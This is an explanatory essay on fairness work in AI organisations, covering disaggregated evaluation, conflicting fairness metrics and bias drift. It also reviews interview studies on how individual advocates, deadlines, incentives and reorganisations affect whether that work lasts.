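# Fairness Work in AI Organisations and the Organisational Support It Needs to Last

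## What fairness work involves

Fairness work is an organisation's effort to find, measure, reduce and monitor the ways an AI system serves or treats some groups worse than others. The groups may differ by race, sex, age, accent, income or country, and the systems range from speech recognition to software that screens job applicants. Companies usually place the work under responsible AI, which also covers privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The people who do it are practitioners, meaning anyone whose job shapes an AI product, such as engineers, data scientists, designers, product managers and lawyers.

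### How a system comes to serve groups unequally

An AI system can fail one group more often than another even when nobody intended it and the system never receives anyone's race or sex as an input. Thin or noisy data is a common cause, because a model's predictions tend to be worse for people about whom it has few good examples to learn from. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) cites research that traces disparities in credit scores to noisier data on minority and low-income borrowers, not to the scoring model. A model can also be too crude. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, used to value homes for property tax with formulas that applied the same coefficients across a whole township. This pulled the estimates towards the middle, so owners of cheap homes paid tax on a larger share of their home's value than owners of expensive ones. Sometimes the cause lies outside the model. Liu mentions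 a gender-neutral job advertisement that reached fewer women because advertising to women costs more.

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) collects several of the best-known cases. Five commercial speech-recognition systems made far more word errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. A system that picked patients for extra care gave different risk scores to Black and white patients in comparable health. Six object-recognition systems did worse on photographs from poorer countries and households.

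Fairness work involves checking for gaps in both directions, because the disadvantaged group is not always the one a team expects. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced applicants with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured applicants with distinctively Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues count a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

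### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a voice system for its customer-service line and counts an error whenever the system misunderstands what a caller wants. The system has 10,000 users, each of whom calls once. Group A has 8,000 users and an error rate of 5%, or 400 errors. Group B has 2,000 users, who speak with a regional accent, and an error rate of 15%, or 300 errors. The overall error rate is 7% (700 errors in 10,000 calls), which meets the company's release target of 8% or lower.

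Group B's error rate is nevertheless three times group A's. Group B makes up a fifth of the users but accounts for 43% of the errors. The target does little to protect it. If group A's rate stayed at 5%, group B's could rise to 20% before the overall rate exceeded 8%. The smaller the group, the higher its error rate can be without the system missing the target. If group B had only 500 of the 10,000 users, its error rate could reach 65% and the system would still pass.

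The standard way to catch this is disaggregated evaluation, measuring a system's performance separately for each group instead of as one average. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in the decisions around it.

### From choosing groups to fixing the gap

A team first has to decide whom to compare. In the example, somebody had to think of accent; a split by age or sex might have shown nothing. Looking at one category at a time can also miss problems for people who belong to two groups. Barocas and colleagues point to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of three commercial programs that classified faces by gender. The programs had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women or darker-skinned people overall. The team also has to decide which harms to look for. Besides making errors, a system can produce text that demeans or stereotypes a group. It can do this even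 if it makes no more errors for that group's members, so the team needs a different test to find it.

These choices are harder to make inside a company than in theory. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) interviewed and ran workshops with 33 practitioners from ten product teams at three technology companies. Most of the teams had no regular contact with the people their systems might fail, so they relied on their own experience. They also chose which groups to prioritise partly by convenience. A member of one team cited British English as a gap the team could close quickly, though AI systems do not tend to neglect its speakers.

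The next step is measurement, which needs a metric and data. People have different interests in the choice of metric, since a fraud detector's false alarms harm innocent customers, while the fraud it misses costs someone else money. One team in the workshops described a near-fight between colleagues who wanted the strictest possible model and a business side that did not want to flag so many clients. The people whose payments the system might wrongly flag were not part of that discussion.

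The test set must record which group each person belongs to, and often it does not. Several teams told Madaio and colleagues that their company's privacy rules kept them from getting demographic data. Some considered asking fellow employees to supply it, which would have produced a test set of people much like those who built the system. The test set must also include enough people from each group. In the example, an error rate of 15% among 2,000 callers is accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points. If the company had tested only 20 callers from group B and found three errors, the measured rate would also be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Better data costs money, and some teams' leaders wanted evidence of a gap before they would pay for the evaluation that could provide it.

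If the gap is real, somebody must judge whether it matters, and the wording alone can sway them. "Accuracy of 95% and 85%" sounds milder than "three times as many errors", though both describe the same system. The cause of the gap matters too. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when the groups' circumstances differ, as they do in health. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness, and recommend analyses that control for such differences. If group B's callers more often ring from noisy streets, the company should compare callers at the same noise level. That comparison may explain the gap and so show the engineers where to look, but it does not excuse the gap, since the system still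 misunderstands 300 callers from group B.

There is a further complication, which no amount of data removes: reasonable definitions of fairness can contradict one another. Consider a system that answers yes or no, for instance to loan applications. Demographic parity requires the same share of yes answers in every group. Equalised odds requires that qualified people get a yes equally often in every group, and that unqualified people do too. The two are linked by a simple sum:

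share of yes answers = (yes rate among the qualified × share qualified) + (yes rate among the unqualified × share unqualified)

If the share of qualified people differs between two groups, a system that satisfies equalised odds will break demographic parity. The only exception is a system that approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes choosing a metric as a policy choice. An organisation therefore needs someone with authority to make that choice, and a data scientist working alone usually lacks that authority.

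Engineers can try to fix a gap before, during or after training. The company in the example could collect more recordings of group B's accent or give the existing ones more weight. It could change the training objective to penalise unequal error rates. Or it could leave the model unchanged and adjust the threshold at which the system passes a caller to a human. It could also delay the release until the gap closes.

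None of the technical fixes is certain to work. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm (2026)* tested a correction that engineers apply to a finished model, using 21 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of them, the correction never brought the gap under the conventional limit of 0.1. In another five, the gap fell below the limit but rose above it again when the researchers simulated a change in conditions. The researchers chose the size of that change, so these five cases are weak evidence of how often such relapses happen in practice.

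### Why one check is not enough

The last task, monitoring, begins at release and has no natural end. A gap can open, close or reverse whenever the users, the model or the surrounding data change. The invented company might see either of these changes in its second year:

| Situation | Group A | Group B | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At release | 8,000 users, 5% errors | 2,000 users, 15% errors | 7% |
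| More of group B sign up | 6,000 users, 5% errors | 4,000 users, 15% errors | 9% |
| A new model version | 8,000 users, 3% errors | 2,000 users, 20% errors | 6.4% |

In the second row, the model is unchanged but now misses the 8% target. The third row is more worrying because group B is worse off than before, yet the team could reasonably see the improved overall rate as a success.

Real systems behave in both ways. In Cook County's southern suburbs, home prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive rose by about a quarter. The county revalues homes there only every three years. Liu found that the relative over-taxing of cheap homes shrank by nearly a fifth under the 2017 valuations, before the 2020 reassessment, so the drift happened to help in that period. Liu argues that fairness checks should be timed to market movements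 rather than a fixed schedule.

A model can become less fair over time, and updating it does not reliably prevent this. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 2013 surgical cases from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then tracked the models for ten years. The accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three. The researchers also ran versions that they recalibrated whenever overall performance slipped. Recalibration returned the gap to near its starting size for readmission, slowed its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia.

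Many organisations now rent a language model from a provider, which may change the model without anyone in the organisation noticing. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from several providers to decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test a year later. By then, two of the four original models had been retired and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth still had the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. For instance, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its former size. Facchini does not claim that this preference is unfair. The finding shows that a measurement of bias can become outdated, which suggests testing again whenever the provider changes the model.

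Monitoring also needs information that a live system may not produce. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness (2026)* notes that data protection law may prevent an organisation from collecting sensitive attributes, and that estimating a model's fairness without labelled data has proven mathematical limits.

The work is therefore shared by people in many jobs. A product manager sets the release target and the schedule. Data scientists split the results by group, engineers retrain the model, and user researchers find out how a failure harms the caller. Lawyers say whether the company may ask callers about their background. Whoever buys the model has to tell the others when the supplier replaces it. The fairness check can stop if any one of these people stops doing their part.

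### What it takes for the work to last

Organisational infrastructure is the set of roles, rules, decision rights, budgets, measures and routines that ensure work gets done regardless of who holds each post. Decision rights are the formal authority to require changes to a system, or to delay or stop its release. For the voice system, infrastructure might consist of a release target for each group as well as for the average, money for new recordings, a named owner, and a rule that every new model version must be tested again. Durable practice is fairness work that continues through staff turnover, reorganisation, deadlines and budget cuts. The company has it if staff still run the test for group B, and still take its results into account in decisions, after the person who proposed it has left.

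Fairness work can fail to last because nobody repeats it. A company finds a gap in how well its model works for different groups, narrows it and publishes the result. Two versions later, the published figure no longer applies to the model in use.

Fairness work can also continue in name while becoming superficial. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes practitioners who ran every metric in a fairness toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, and others whose deadlines left time only for a surface-level look. At the voice company, someone would mark the fairness check as complete each quarter based on the 7% average.

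Fairness work can also stop when a person or a team leaves. This is an obvious risk where individual advocates started the work, which Deng and colleagues report was typical in the earlier studies. They add that even official posts are often fragile.

Fixing one of these failures can leave the others in place. A compulsory annual test will continue after its designer leaves, but it may still be a formality. A skilled advocate may run a rigorous test every month, then leave for another job with the only working copy of the method.

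Most of the evidence on fairness work comes from interviews. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI in industry, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show what practitioners experience and what they believe would help, but they cannot by themselves establish that a given kind of support makes the work last.

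## Madaio et al. (2020): fairness work that depends on individual advocates

To design a fairness checklist that AI teams would use, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) asked 48 practitioners how teams already dealt with fairness. They learned that fairness work happened mostly because particular employees cared about it, and that usually no process required anyone to do it. Their paper, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, won a Best Paper Award at CHI 2020, a conference on human–computer interaction. The 2022 workshop study of ten product teams had the same first author but was a separate project.

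### Two earlier studies

In the 2010s, researchers on algorithmic fairness mostly defined fairness and developed methods for correcting models. Few had asked the people who build AI systems how they dealt with fairness in their work. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns were among the first to do so, in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support...* (2018). In late 2016 they interviewed 27 people who built, bought or managed machine-learning systems for public bodies in five countries outside the United States. These bodies included tax offices, police forces, justice ministries and child protection services. The interviewer took notes because public bodies often forbid recordings.

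These practitioners handled fairness mainly through habit and personal judgement. A lead modeller at one tax agency kept an informal list of variables that the team did not use in its models, including age and location, although the law allowed both. A modeller in a justice ministry left race out of a model that predicted reoffending, even after a foreign academic asked why the team was ignoring something so predictive. The modeller explained that the data recorded convictions, not offences, and the chance of a conviction may differ by race.

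Both decisions were deliberate, but the next person in the job does not have to follow an informal list. Veale and colleagues saw this as a serious risk because public bodies kept losing their quantitative staff. Several interviewees had just changed jobs or were about to. One modeller's manager called them "the single point of failure for the entire force". The remark seems to have been about modelling in general, but any fairness work that person did could also be lost if they left. Veale and colleagues thought that handover notes could preserve some informal practices, but were less hopeful that they could preserve the critical skills that had led someone to start those practices.

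For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 industry practitioners from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then analysed an anonymous survey of 267 industry practitioners. Interviewees often worked on fairness in their own time and on their own initiative, and most said their organisations did not generally reward it. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all".

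Many teams learned of serious problems from customer complaints or the press. Fixing a problem could also depend on who was on the team. Customers complained to one company that its image-captioning system misidentified major celebrities from some countries. A developer explained that adding more photographs was harder than it sounds because nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like. The developer could have spotted a mislabelled picture of Beyoncé but not one of a Taiwanese star.

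Holstein and colleagues recruited interviewees through referrals and by approaching teams whose products the press had criticised for bias. They warned that these interviewees may have been unusually motivated. If so, the survey figures are a better guide than the interviews to how ordinary teams ranked fairness, though the survey also spread by referral.

### Interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners

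Madaio and colleagues recruited in much the same way. They posted invitations on mailing lists and social media, wrote to contacts at technology companies, and asked everyone to pass the message on to colleagues who worked on AI, a method called snowball sampling. The 48 participants came from 12 technology companies and worked on 37 projects, which included consulting work for clients as well as products and services. The projects were in fields as different as healthcare, advertising, government, finance and education.

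Fifteen participants were product or program managers and 13 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. There were also five designers or design researchers, five software engineers, four researchers, three consultants and three content editors. This range is a strength of the study because managers who set schedules may see a delay differently from the engineers who work to them.

The researchers began with 14 video interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked participants how they found and dealt with fairness problems, and what they would or would not want from a checklist. They showed participants a checklist for surgical teams as an example, but no fairness checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and others at their institution drafted a fairness checklist.

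The researchers then held two rounds of workshops with 38 people, some of whom they had already interviewed. The first round had eight workshops and 19 participants. Participants stuck notes on the draft checklist with suggested changes, and used coloured dots to mark items that their own team would find especially easy or difficult. The researchers used their comments to draw storyboards, short picture sequences of a checklist succeeding or failing inside a company. In the second round, participants commented on a revised draft, reacted to the storyboards and made up their own. This round had 19 workshops for 21 people, so nearly all had a single participant, which may have made it easier to speak frankly about an employer.

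Two of the authors labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels into categories and drew out broader themes. They adapted this procedure from grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from the data instead of testing an existing hypothesis. Findings from early sessions shaped the questions and activities in later ones. This kind of design is good for finding out how something works but poor for counting how often it happens, because participants in different sessions did not all answer the same questions.

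### How ad hoc advocacy works

Many participants described fairness as a matter of personal conviction. One said they should do the right thing whether or not the customer came back. Several also thought fairness mattered to their organisation's reputation, and one who worked in consulting saw it as part of helping clients earn their own customers' trust. Participants with these convictions still had to go through several stages before they could change a product.

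Fairness work depends first on somebody noticing a problem. Many teams assessed their systems for possible harms, but often only "by happenstance", as one data scientist or machine-learning engineer put it. One participant said that the team had no process or tool for checking fairness. Occasionally an engineer would spot something that looked unfair, and the engineers would discuss it and find a fix for that case. Many participants told similar stories, in which problems came to light because colleagues sat near each other or met in a hallway.

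The problems a team finds this way depend on who is in it. With the hypothetical voice system that misunderstands 15% of callers with a regional accent, an engineer with that accent might discover the problem on the first day of testing, while a team without one might never look. Good intentions do not make up for this missing experience. Many participants were anxious about harms they might be missing, and one said that part of the problem is that "people don't know what to ask".

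A person who has noticed something then needs an occasion to mention it. "There's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something," said the participant who had talked of happenstance. The only way to raise the matter was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel", and this person was already the squeaky wheel "about too many things". Colleagues' patience is presumably limited, so an advocate who raises one concern may find it harder to get them to listen to the next.

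Speaking up also carries a social risk. Participants described criticism of people who seemed to slow the work down. A designer or design researcher asked how a company could let employees raise problems without being labelled a "troublemaker" or "the stop-ship person". The same participant recalled a panel at which senior employees urged junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers. The participant thought this was easy for a senior person to say and much harder for juniors to do. Madaio and colleagues do not describe anyone who lost a job or a promotion over fairness, so the evidence here is mostly of what people feared, though fear alone can keep someone quiet.

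Even when an advocate speaks up and everyone agrees, fairness work has to compete for time with tasks that the company officially requires. "I get paid to go fast," said a software engineer whose competitors released weekly. A product or program manager said that even when everyone in the room cares about fairness, the team always has more priorities than time, and "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes".

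That remark is probably the most important in the paper for understanding what makes fairness work last. Everyone in this manager's account already cares, so hiring more people who care would not solve the problem. For example, a team with ten working days before a release and eleven days of required tasks already has to drop or shorten something. It will probably not run a two-day test of regional accents that no rule requires and nobody outside the team expects.

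An advocate who gets past these obstacles may still see the work stop at release. Participants who worked on products or services typically said that after release their teams tracked metrics such as user adoption, revenue and speed, but not fairness, even when they had checked for possible harms beforehand. If a fairness gap later opened or widened, the advocate would have to notice it, raise it and find time for it again.

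### Comparisons with internationalisation and privacy

Some participants had seen other neglected concerns become routine, and they drew on that experience to think about fairness. One product or program manager had worked on internationalisation, which means preparing software for use in other languages and countries. When this person joined the company, there was no internationalisation checklist and the situation was "a total cowboy". Developers wrote code without planning for translation, and it broke when someone tried to translate it. Every day, files for the international versions disrupted the company's software build, which assembles everyone's code into a working program. It "took years" to move the work upstream to the people who wrote the code.

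Madaio and colleagues saw fairness work begin the same way internationalisation had. Employees without much authority developed their own methods because leadership provided none. Internationalisation eventually spread to the rest of the company, but fairness work had not yet done so.

The comparison may be too hopeful. A broken build interrupts colleagues' work the same day, so they have a selfish reason to fix it. An accent gap doesn't interrupt anyone's work inside the company, because the voice system still meets its overall release target and the people it fails are customers whom the developers may never meet. Internationalisation also comes to mind because it succeeded, which makes it a biased example. A concern that employees pushed for years without result would be a less obvious example, and some of those employees might have left.

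Privacy offered a different model. A software engineer said that product teams had spent about five years turning general commitments on privacy and trust into practice, because "that was the last big thing we had to do". Each team had to work out some details for its own product, and the engineer expected the same with fairness. Participants said that product managers typically led this kind of adaptation.

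The phrase "had to do" suggests that privacy work, unlike internationalisation in the earlier story, was never left to volunteers. There was also legal pressure to do it. Deng and colleagues report that in studies from 2019 to 2022, practitioners' main concern was privacy, because of laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. We therefore cannot tell from the history of privacy work whether an internal process would have been enough without that pressure.

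Employees of large companies could point to existing procedures for security, privacy and accessibility as models for fairness work. One said that teams would now hold back a release over accessibility problems. Participants from start-ups said they had no formal process for any part of software development, so an advocate there could not add a fairness question to an existing review.

Many participants believed that fairness would become a formal process only if leaders made it a priority, and some wanted it among the key performance indicators (KPIs) by which companies judge their teams. For the "squeaky wheel" participant, it "was magic" when a chief technology officer said that staff needed to think about ethics, because someone with authority had now asked for it. But the participant could not enforce anything across an organisation of a thousand people. The best available plan was to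 write a list of questions, publicise it and hope that leadership would get people to use it.

In this story, the executive's remark made fairness a legitimate subject, so it was presumably easier for the advocate to raise. The advocate's other problems remained, because the remark did not give anyone time for the work, make it part of anyone's job or let the advocate insist on an answer.

### What the study can and cannot support

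People who spend an hour or more helping to design a fairness checklist probably care about fairness more than their colleagues do, and they are likely to pass the invitation to others like them. The sample therefore probably contains too many advocates and too few of the people they have to persuade.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied that second group more closely. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing one technology organisation, mainly by sitting in on meetings and working sessions. The organisation had a governance team that supplied templates, workflows and training on responsible AI (the "RAI" of the title). Yet in project meetings that the governance team was invited to, the subject came up once, in passing. A data scientist completing a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she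 would use the assessment templates only if the company made her.

Nahar and colleagues argue that earlier research, including the 2020 checklist study, mainly examined people who were already motivated. Their evidence comes from a single organisation that did not allow recordings, so it cannot show how common such indifference is. But it suggests that the checklist study's 48 participants may give the misleading impression that practitioners are willing and only their companies hold them back. Some practitioners are unwilling, and if there are many of them, fairness work depends on its few advocates even more than Madaio and colleagues concluded.

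Madaio and colleagues also do not report how common ad hoc advocacy was. They write that "many" or "several" participants held a view, without giving numbers. Their account of current practice quotes eight of the 48 participants, and three of its ten quotations come from the "squeaky wheel" participant. This is normal in interview research, where quotations illustrate themes drawn from all the transcripts, but readers cannot work out how many of the 37 projects relied on an advocate. The paper also does not break the participants down by company. If a large share came from one employer, that employer's culture would strongly influence the results.

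The setting may also have influenced the answers. Participants had come to talk about a checklist, and the interviewers showed them one from surgery, which encourages people to describe their problems as a lack of procedure. They might have put more weight on money, skills or customers' demands if the study had not started with checklists.

Other research makes the central finding more credible. Deng and colleagues cite nine studies for the same pattern, including this one and the study by Holstein and colleagues, so one unusual sample could not have produced it. But these studies are weaker evidence than nine independent confirmations, because studies that recruit motivated people by referral can all be wrong in the same direction.

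The evidence is weakest on whether the work lasts, because Madaio and colleagues recorded participants' views at one point in time and did not follow their projects. To measure whether it lasts, researchers would have to list the fairness efforts under way at a set of companies, record which had an official process behind them and which had only an advocate, and check a year or two later which had survived.

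None of the participants quoted by Madaio et al. describes an effort that ended because its advocate left. They describe concerns that nobody raised or that were set aside for other work. The people Veale and colleagues interviewed spoke more directly about the danger of staff departures, but as a risk they anticipated rather than a measured loss. The 2020 study therefore supports the claim that fairness work at these companies depended on individuals and was easily displaced. It provides no survival rate, so it does not show that most such efforts die out.

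The study provides even less evidence about what would make the work last. Participants predicted, with good reason, that a formal process would help, but Madaio and colleagues did not compare teams with and without one. The closest they came was collecting participants' recollections of internationalisation, privacy and accessibility work, where formal procedures and lasting practice seemed to arrive together. Those recollections cannot show which caused the other, or whether pressure from executives, customers or the law caused both.

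Madaio and colleagues called their study a first step and planned to try the checklist with teams. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), involved 13 practitioners, including three who had already used the checklist, from seven organisations. It again recruited partly by referral and relied on interviews, so it cannot show whether the checklist made fairness work last longer. Almost all the participants were unsure who should be responsible for adapting the checklist to their team's needs, and one called the job "a gray zone" without a clear owner.

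## Incentives, deadlines and the risks advocates carry

Product teams usually get credit for releasing on time and for raising numbers such as revenue or monthly users. Fairness work rarely raises those numbers, and it takes time away from work that does. The voice system in the earlier example had an overall error rate of 7%, which already met its release target of 8%. Suppose the team spent two months recording more of group B's accent and cut that group's error rate from 15% to 5%. The overall rate would fall to 5%, but the release would be two months late, and the system had met its target without the extra work.

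The gap can persist even if nobody at this company opposes fairness. An employee who asks for the two months is asking colleagues to give up something their managers judge them on. Colleagues who refuse may still remember that the employee tried to delay the release.

### Ethics workers without authority

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people to study the work of bringing ethics into AI products. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without that focus and could describe how ethics staff appeared to people outside their field. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers. Four interviewees did not allow recording. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences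 and webinars on AI ethics, but they did not watch product teams at work, so their account of life inside the companies rests on the interviews.

Ali and colleagues interpret these interviews through decoupling, an idea the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out in 1977. Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the intended result. At the voice company, a fairness policy that nobody acts on would be the first kind of gap. The second kind would exist if staff measured group B's error rate every quarter and filed the results, but the rate stayed at 15%.

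Ali and colleagues expect that AI ethics practices will commonly fall short of their intended results. It has become embarrassing for a company under public scrutiny to ignore its own policy. But if an activity's results are hard to measure, a company can continue it for years without achieving much and still avoid embarrassment.

Where formal structures change little, individuals may try to change things themselves. Ali and colleagues call these people "ethics entrepreneurs", employees who have no authority to require fairness work and so have to persuade others to do it. Many held official responsible AI jobs, unlike the advocates in the 2020 checklist study who raised fairness on their own initiative, but they still depended on goodwill.

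Interviewees described most product teams as agreeable, and one interviewee, whom the researchers call Kate, said everyone wanted to help. But getting teams to act took a lot of diplomacy. Kate rarely used the word "fairness" and told teams that she wanted to help them make a better product. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, found out beforehand who had the most influence on a team so that he could get them into the room when he presented results. Ayesha needed engineers' help but had to be careful about how often she messaged them.

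The ethics workers put more effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that did not, so fairness work could end up where it was welcome instead of where a system most needed it. One of the four outsiders, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that such problems "rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but it suggests that some of these teams had little contact with the people who controlled the schedule.

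### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Launch dates were the most immediate obstacle. Senior leaders set them with investors' expectations in mind, and product managers decided how to spend the time and money available. An ethics worker who wanted a dataset relabelled had to ask the product manager to pay for it from the project's funds if the company had no budget for it. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, said teams were not hostile, only under pressure to "get to launch".

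Teams also tended to ask for advice late, after training a model and shortly before its planned release. By then, changes were expensive and there was little time to make them. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage. One of them, Gabriel, asked why teams came to ethics review so late. They probably did so because coming earlier would not have helped them meet any of their targets.

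Many technology companies have a "North Star" metric, a headline figure that all teams are supposed to improve. Some product teams assumed that a fairness fix would make their model less accurate or cost them revenue. Dave often heard this worry but had not seen it come true. Ethics workers also had to prove the value of their work in numbers. James, a PhD student, interned at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform as it was than by slowing it down to reduce harm. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, partly because the company's data systems did not support the search for it.

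This burden of proof is uneven. A company can see a fall in engagement on its own dashboard, but the harm happens outside the company, to people it may not be tracking. Without evidence of that harm, the team carries on as before.

Frequent reorganisations made all of this harder. Companies rearrange their teams partly because of Agile, a style of software development that splits work into small tasks and changes direction often. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. He could not find out what others had already tried, so he risked repeating it.

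Reorganisation is especially damaging to work that rests on personal relationships. It can end the work even when nobody decides to end it and nobody leaves the company. Suppose an advocate at the voice company persuades a product manager to pay for an accent test before every release. The manager agrees out of trust, and neither of them writes it down. Six months later the company moves the manager to another product. The successor takes over the launch date and the error target, which are on paper, but has never heard of the promise. The advocate has to start again with a stranger who is busy learning a new job. If the company moves the advocate instead, the team keeps a sympathetic manager but loses the person who knew how to run the test.

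The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Several interviewees complained of reorganisations, but Ali and colleagues describe only the intern's case in detail. They infer that reorganisations damage relationships from how much ethics workers relied on those relationships.

### How often fairness loses

Ali and colleagues do not say how many interviewees met each obstacle. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos asked 26 practitioners, whose AI projects spanned 23 countries, how they weighed fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. Sixteen left fairness out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable, which could mean delivering on time and telling the customer that some fairness problems remained. Four treated it as a core value, and some of them said they would extend a deadline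 for it.

The interviewers also asked how people weighed fairness against unfinished features. Again, 16 of the 26 put the features first, and one of them called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Five put fairness first or gave it equal weight, three had neglected fairness altogether, and two said the priority depended on the feature.

One data science manager had one of the fullest sets of methods in the sample, including several group fairness metrics and software for comparing fairness with accuracy. Training and tools were evidently not enough, since this manager was also among those who put deadlines first, and said that fairness would lose out unless it was an explicit product requirement.

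Incentives probably do not explain all 16 cases. One practitioner said there had been no trade-off because the project had no fairness requirement. Another said the interview was the first time they had heard of fairness in this sense. When the interviewers asked what made fairness difficult, 12 participants named problems with data and only one named lack of time. People who never attempt fairness work may not find out how long it takes. The counts are also a little rough, because Boufaied and colleagues cite two participants both as having negotiated over fairness and as having left it out.

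### What engineers feel able to do

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied any ethical concerns that software engineers had about their work, whether or not it involved AI. They surveyed 115 people in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses were the most common concern, raised by 17 respondents, followed by privacy, raised by 14. Only three mentioned worsening inequality. The study is therefore evidence about objecting at work in general. Because it recruited people who had concerns, it cannot show how common objections are.

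How an employer reacted depended a good deal on what the engineer was questioning. When one engineer reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes, the company investigated at once and found a data-entry mistake. Challenging a deliberate decision, or asking for work that nobody had ordered, was harder. An interviewee who worked on a virtual-reality product was told that "nobody asked for it" when she suggested options for different skin colours and for one-handed use, which a well-known rival already had.

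Another engineer's client wanted software that rounded down a property's coordinates when deciding who could get insurance. The engineer saw that this would wrongly turn some people away, and proposed a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client said she did not care. The engineer's manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, so he quit.

Some engineers worked slowly on purpose, moved to another project or turned down jobs. Others threatened to leave, which occasionally worked. Faced with a rushed update, a developer of hospital software told his manager to discipline or fire him because he would not put patients at risk, and management reconsidered the update. But refusing did not always stop the project. One respondent turned down a contract for ethical reasons, and the company hired somebody else. The respondent wondered afterwards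 whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly.

Many engineers could not afford to refuse because they had families to support or medical conditions. One interviewee described Indian engineers on H-1B visas, the US visa for skilled workers, who may have to leave the country if they lose their job and do not find another quickly. An interviewee who had received life insurance money after his father's death did not need the pay cheque. An engineer's freedom to object can thus depend on savings and immigration status, which have nothing to do with how serious the problem is.

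### Strain and unequal risk

Advocates who carry these risks for long enough may leave. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He quit after realising that he would have to be the whistle-blower if a problem came up close to a launch, and seeing no protections for anyone in that position. An engineer in the survey by Widder and colleagues raised concerns with executives and started an ethics discussion group, then left after seeing no progress. Neither account covers whether the work survived after they left.

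Others stay in the industry but withdraw. After the insurance dispute, the engineer became cynical and tried not to get too involved in new jobs, so that it would be easier to leave. Another interviewee spent weeks in bed with depression after failing to get a concern resolved. A company might not notice this loss, since the employee still works there but has stopped raising problems.

Malone-Gawu's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), describes "ethical fatigue", the exhaustion of raising fairness again and again in organisations that put other goals first. One AI architect was tired of bringing it up "when every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines". The dissertation reports nine interviewees, but its table lists ten and one passage gives the number as eleven. Malone-Gawu was studying how practitioners understand bias, and the fatigue came up along the way. The study did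 not measure burnout or compare these practitioners with other technology workers, who also get tired of deadlines. The interviews show that some people find fairness work draining, but not that it burns people out faster than other jobs.

Interviewees in both the dissertation and the study by Ali and colleagues said the strain fell more heavily on women and people from racial minorities. Ayesha, a Black woman, said the people most committed to the work often belonged to marginalised groups, because their own experience of discrimination made it matter more to them. They may therefore speak up, and face the consequences, more often. One of Malone-Gawu's participants spoke of ending up as "the conscience in the room". Some of the pushback Ayesha received reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit, yet she felt she had to answer it gracefully. As evidence of the risk of speaking up,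 many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

Dave, who is white, also felt the pressure, and neither study measured how often objecting harmed people's careers in different groups. The pattern is still plausible, and it would also make fairness work less effective. If the only engineer at the voice company who shares group B's accent learns to keep quiet, the company loses an advocate and its best chance of spotting the problem.

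### Start-ups and small firms

The two months of accent recordings would delay one team's launch at a large company, but they would take up a third of the time left for a start-up with six months of money. Widder and colleagues cite earlier research in which some start-ups regarded ethics work as premature. One of their own interviewees said that when the alternative is closing the business, "almost everyone chooses to do something uncomfortable". A former employer of this person had sold user data to advertisers while scrambling for revenue.

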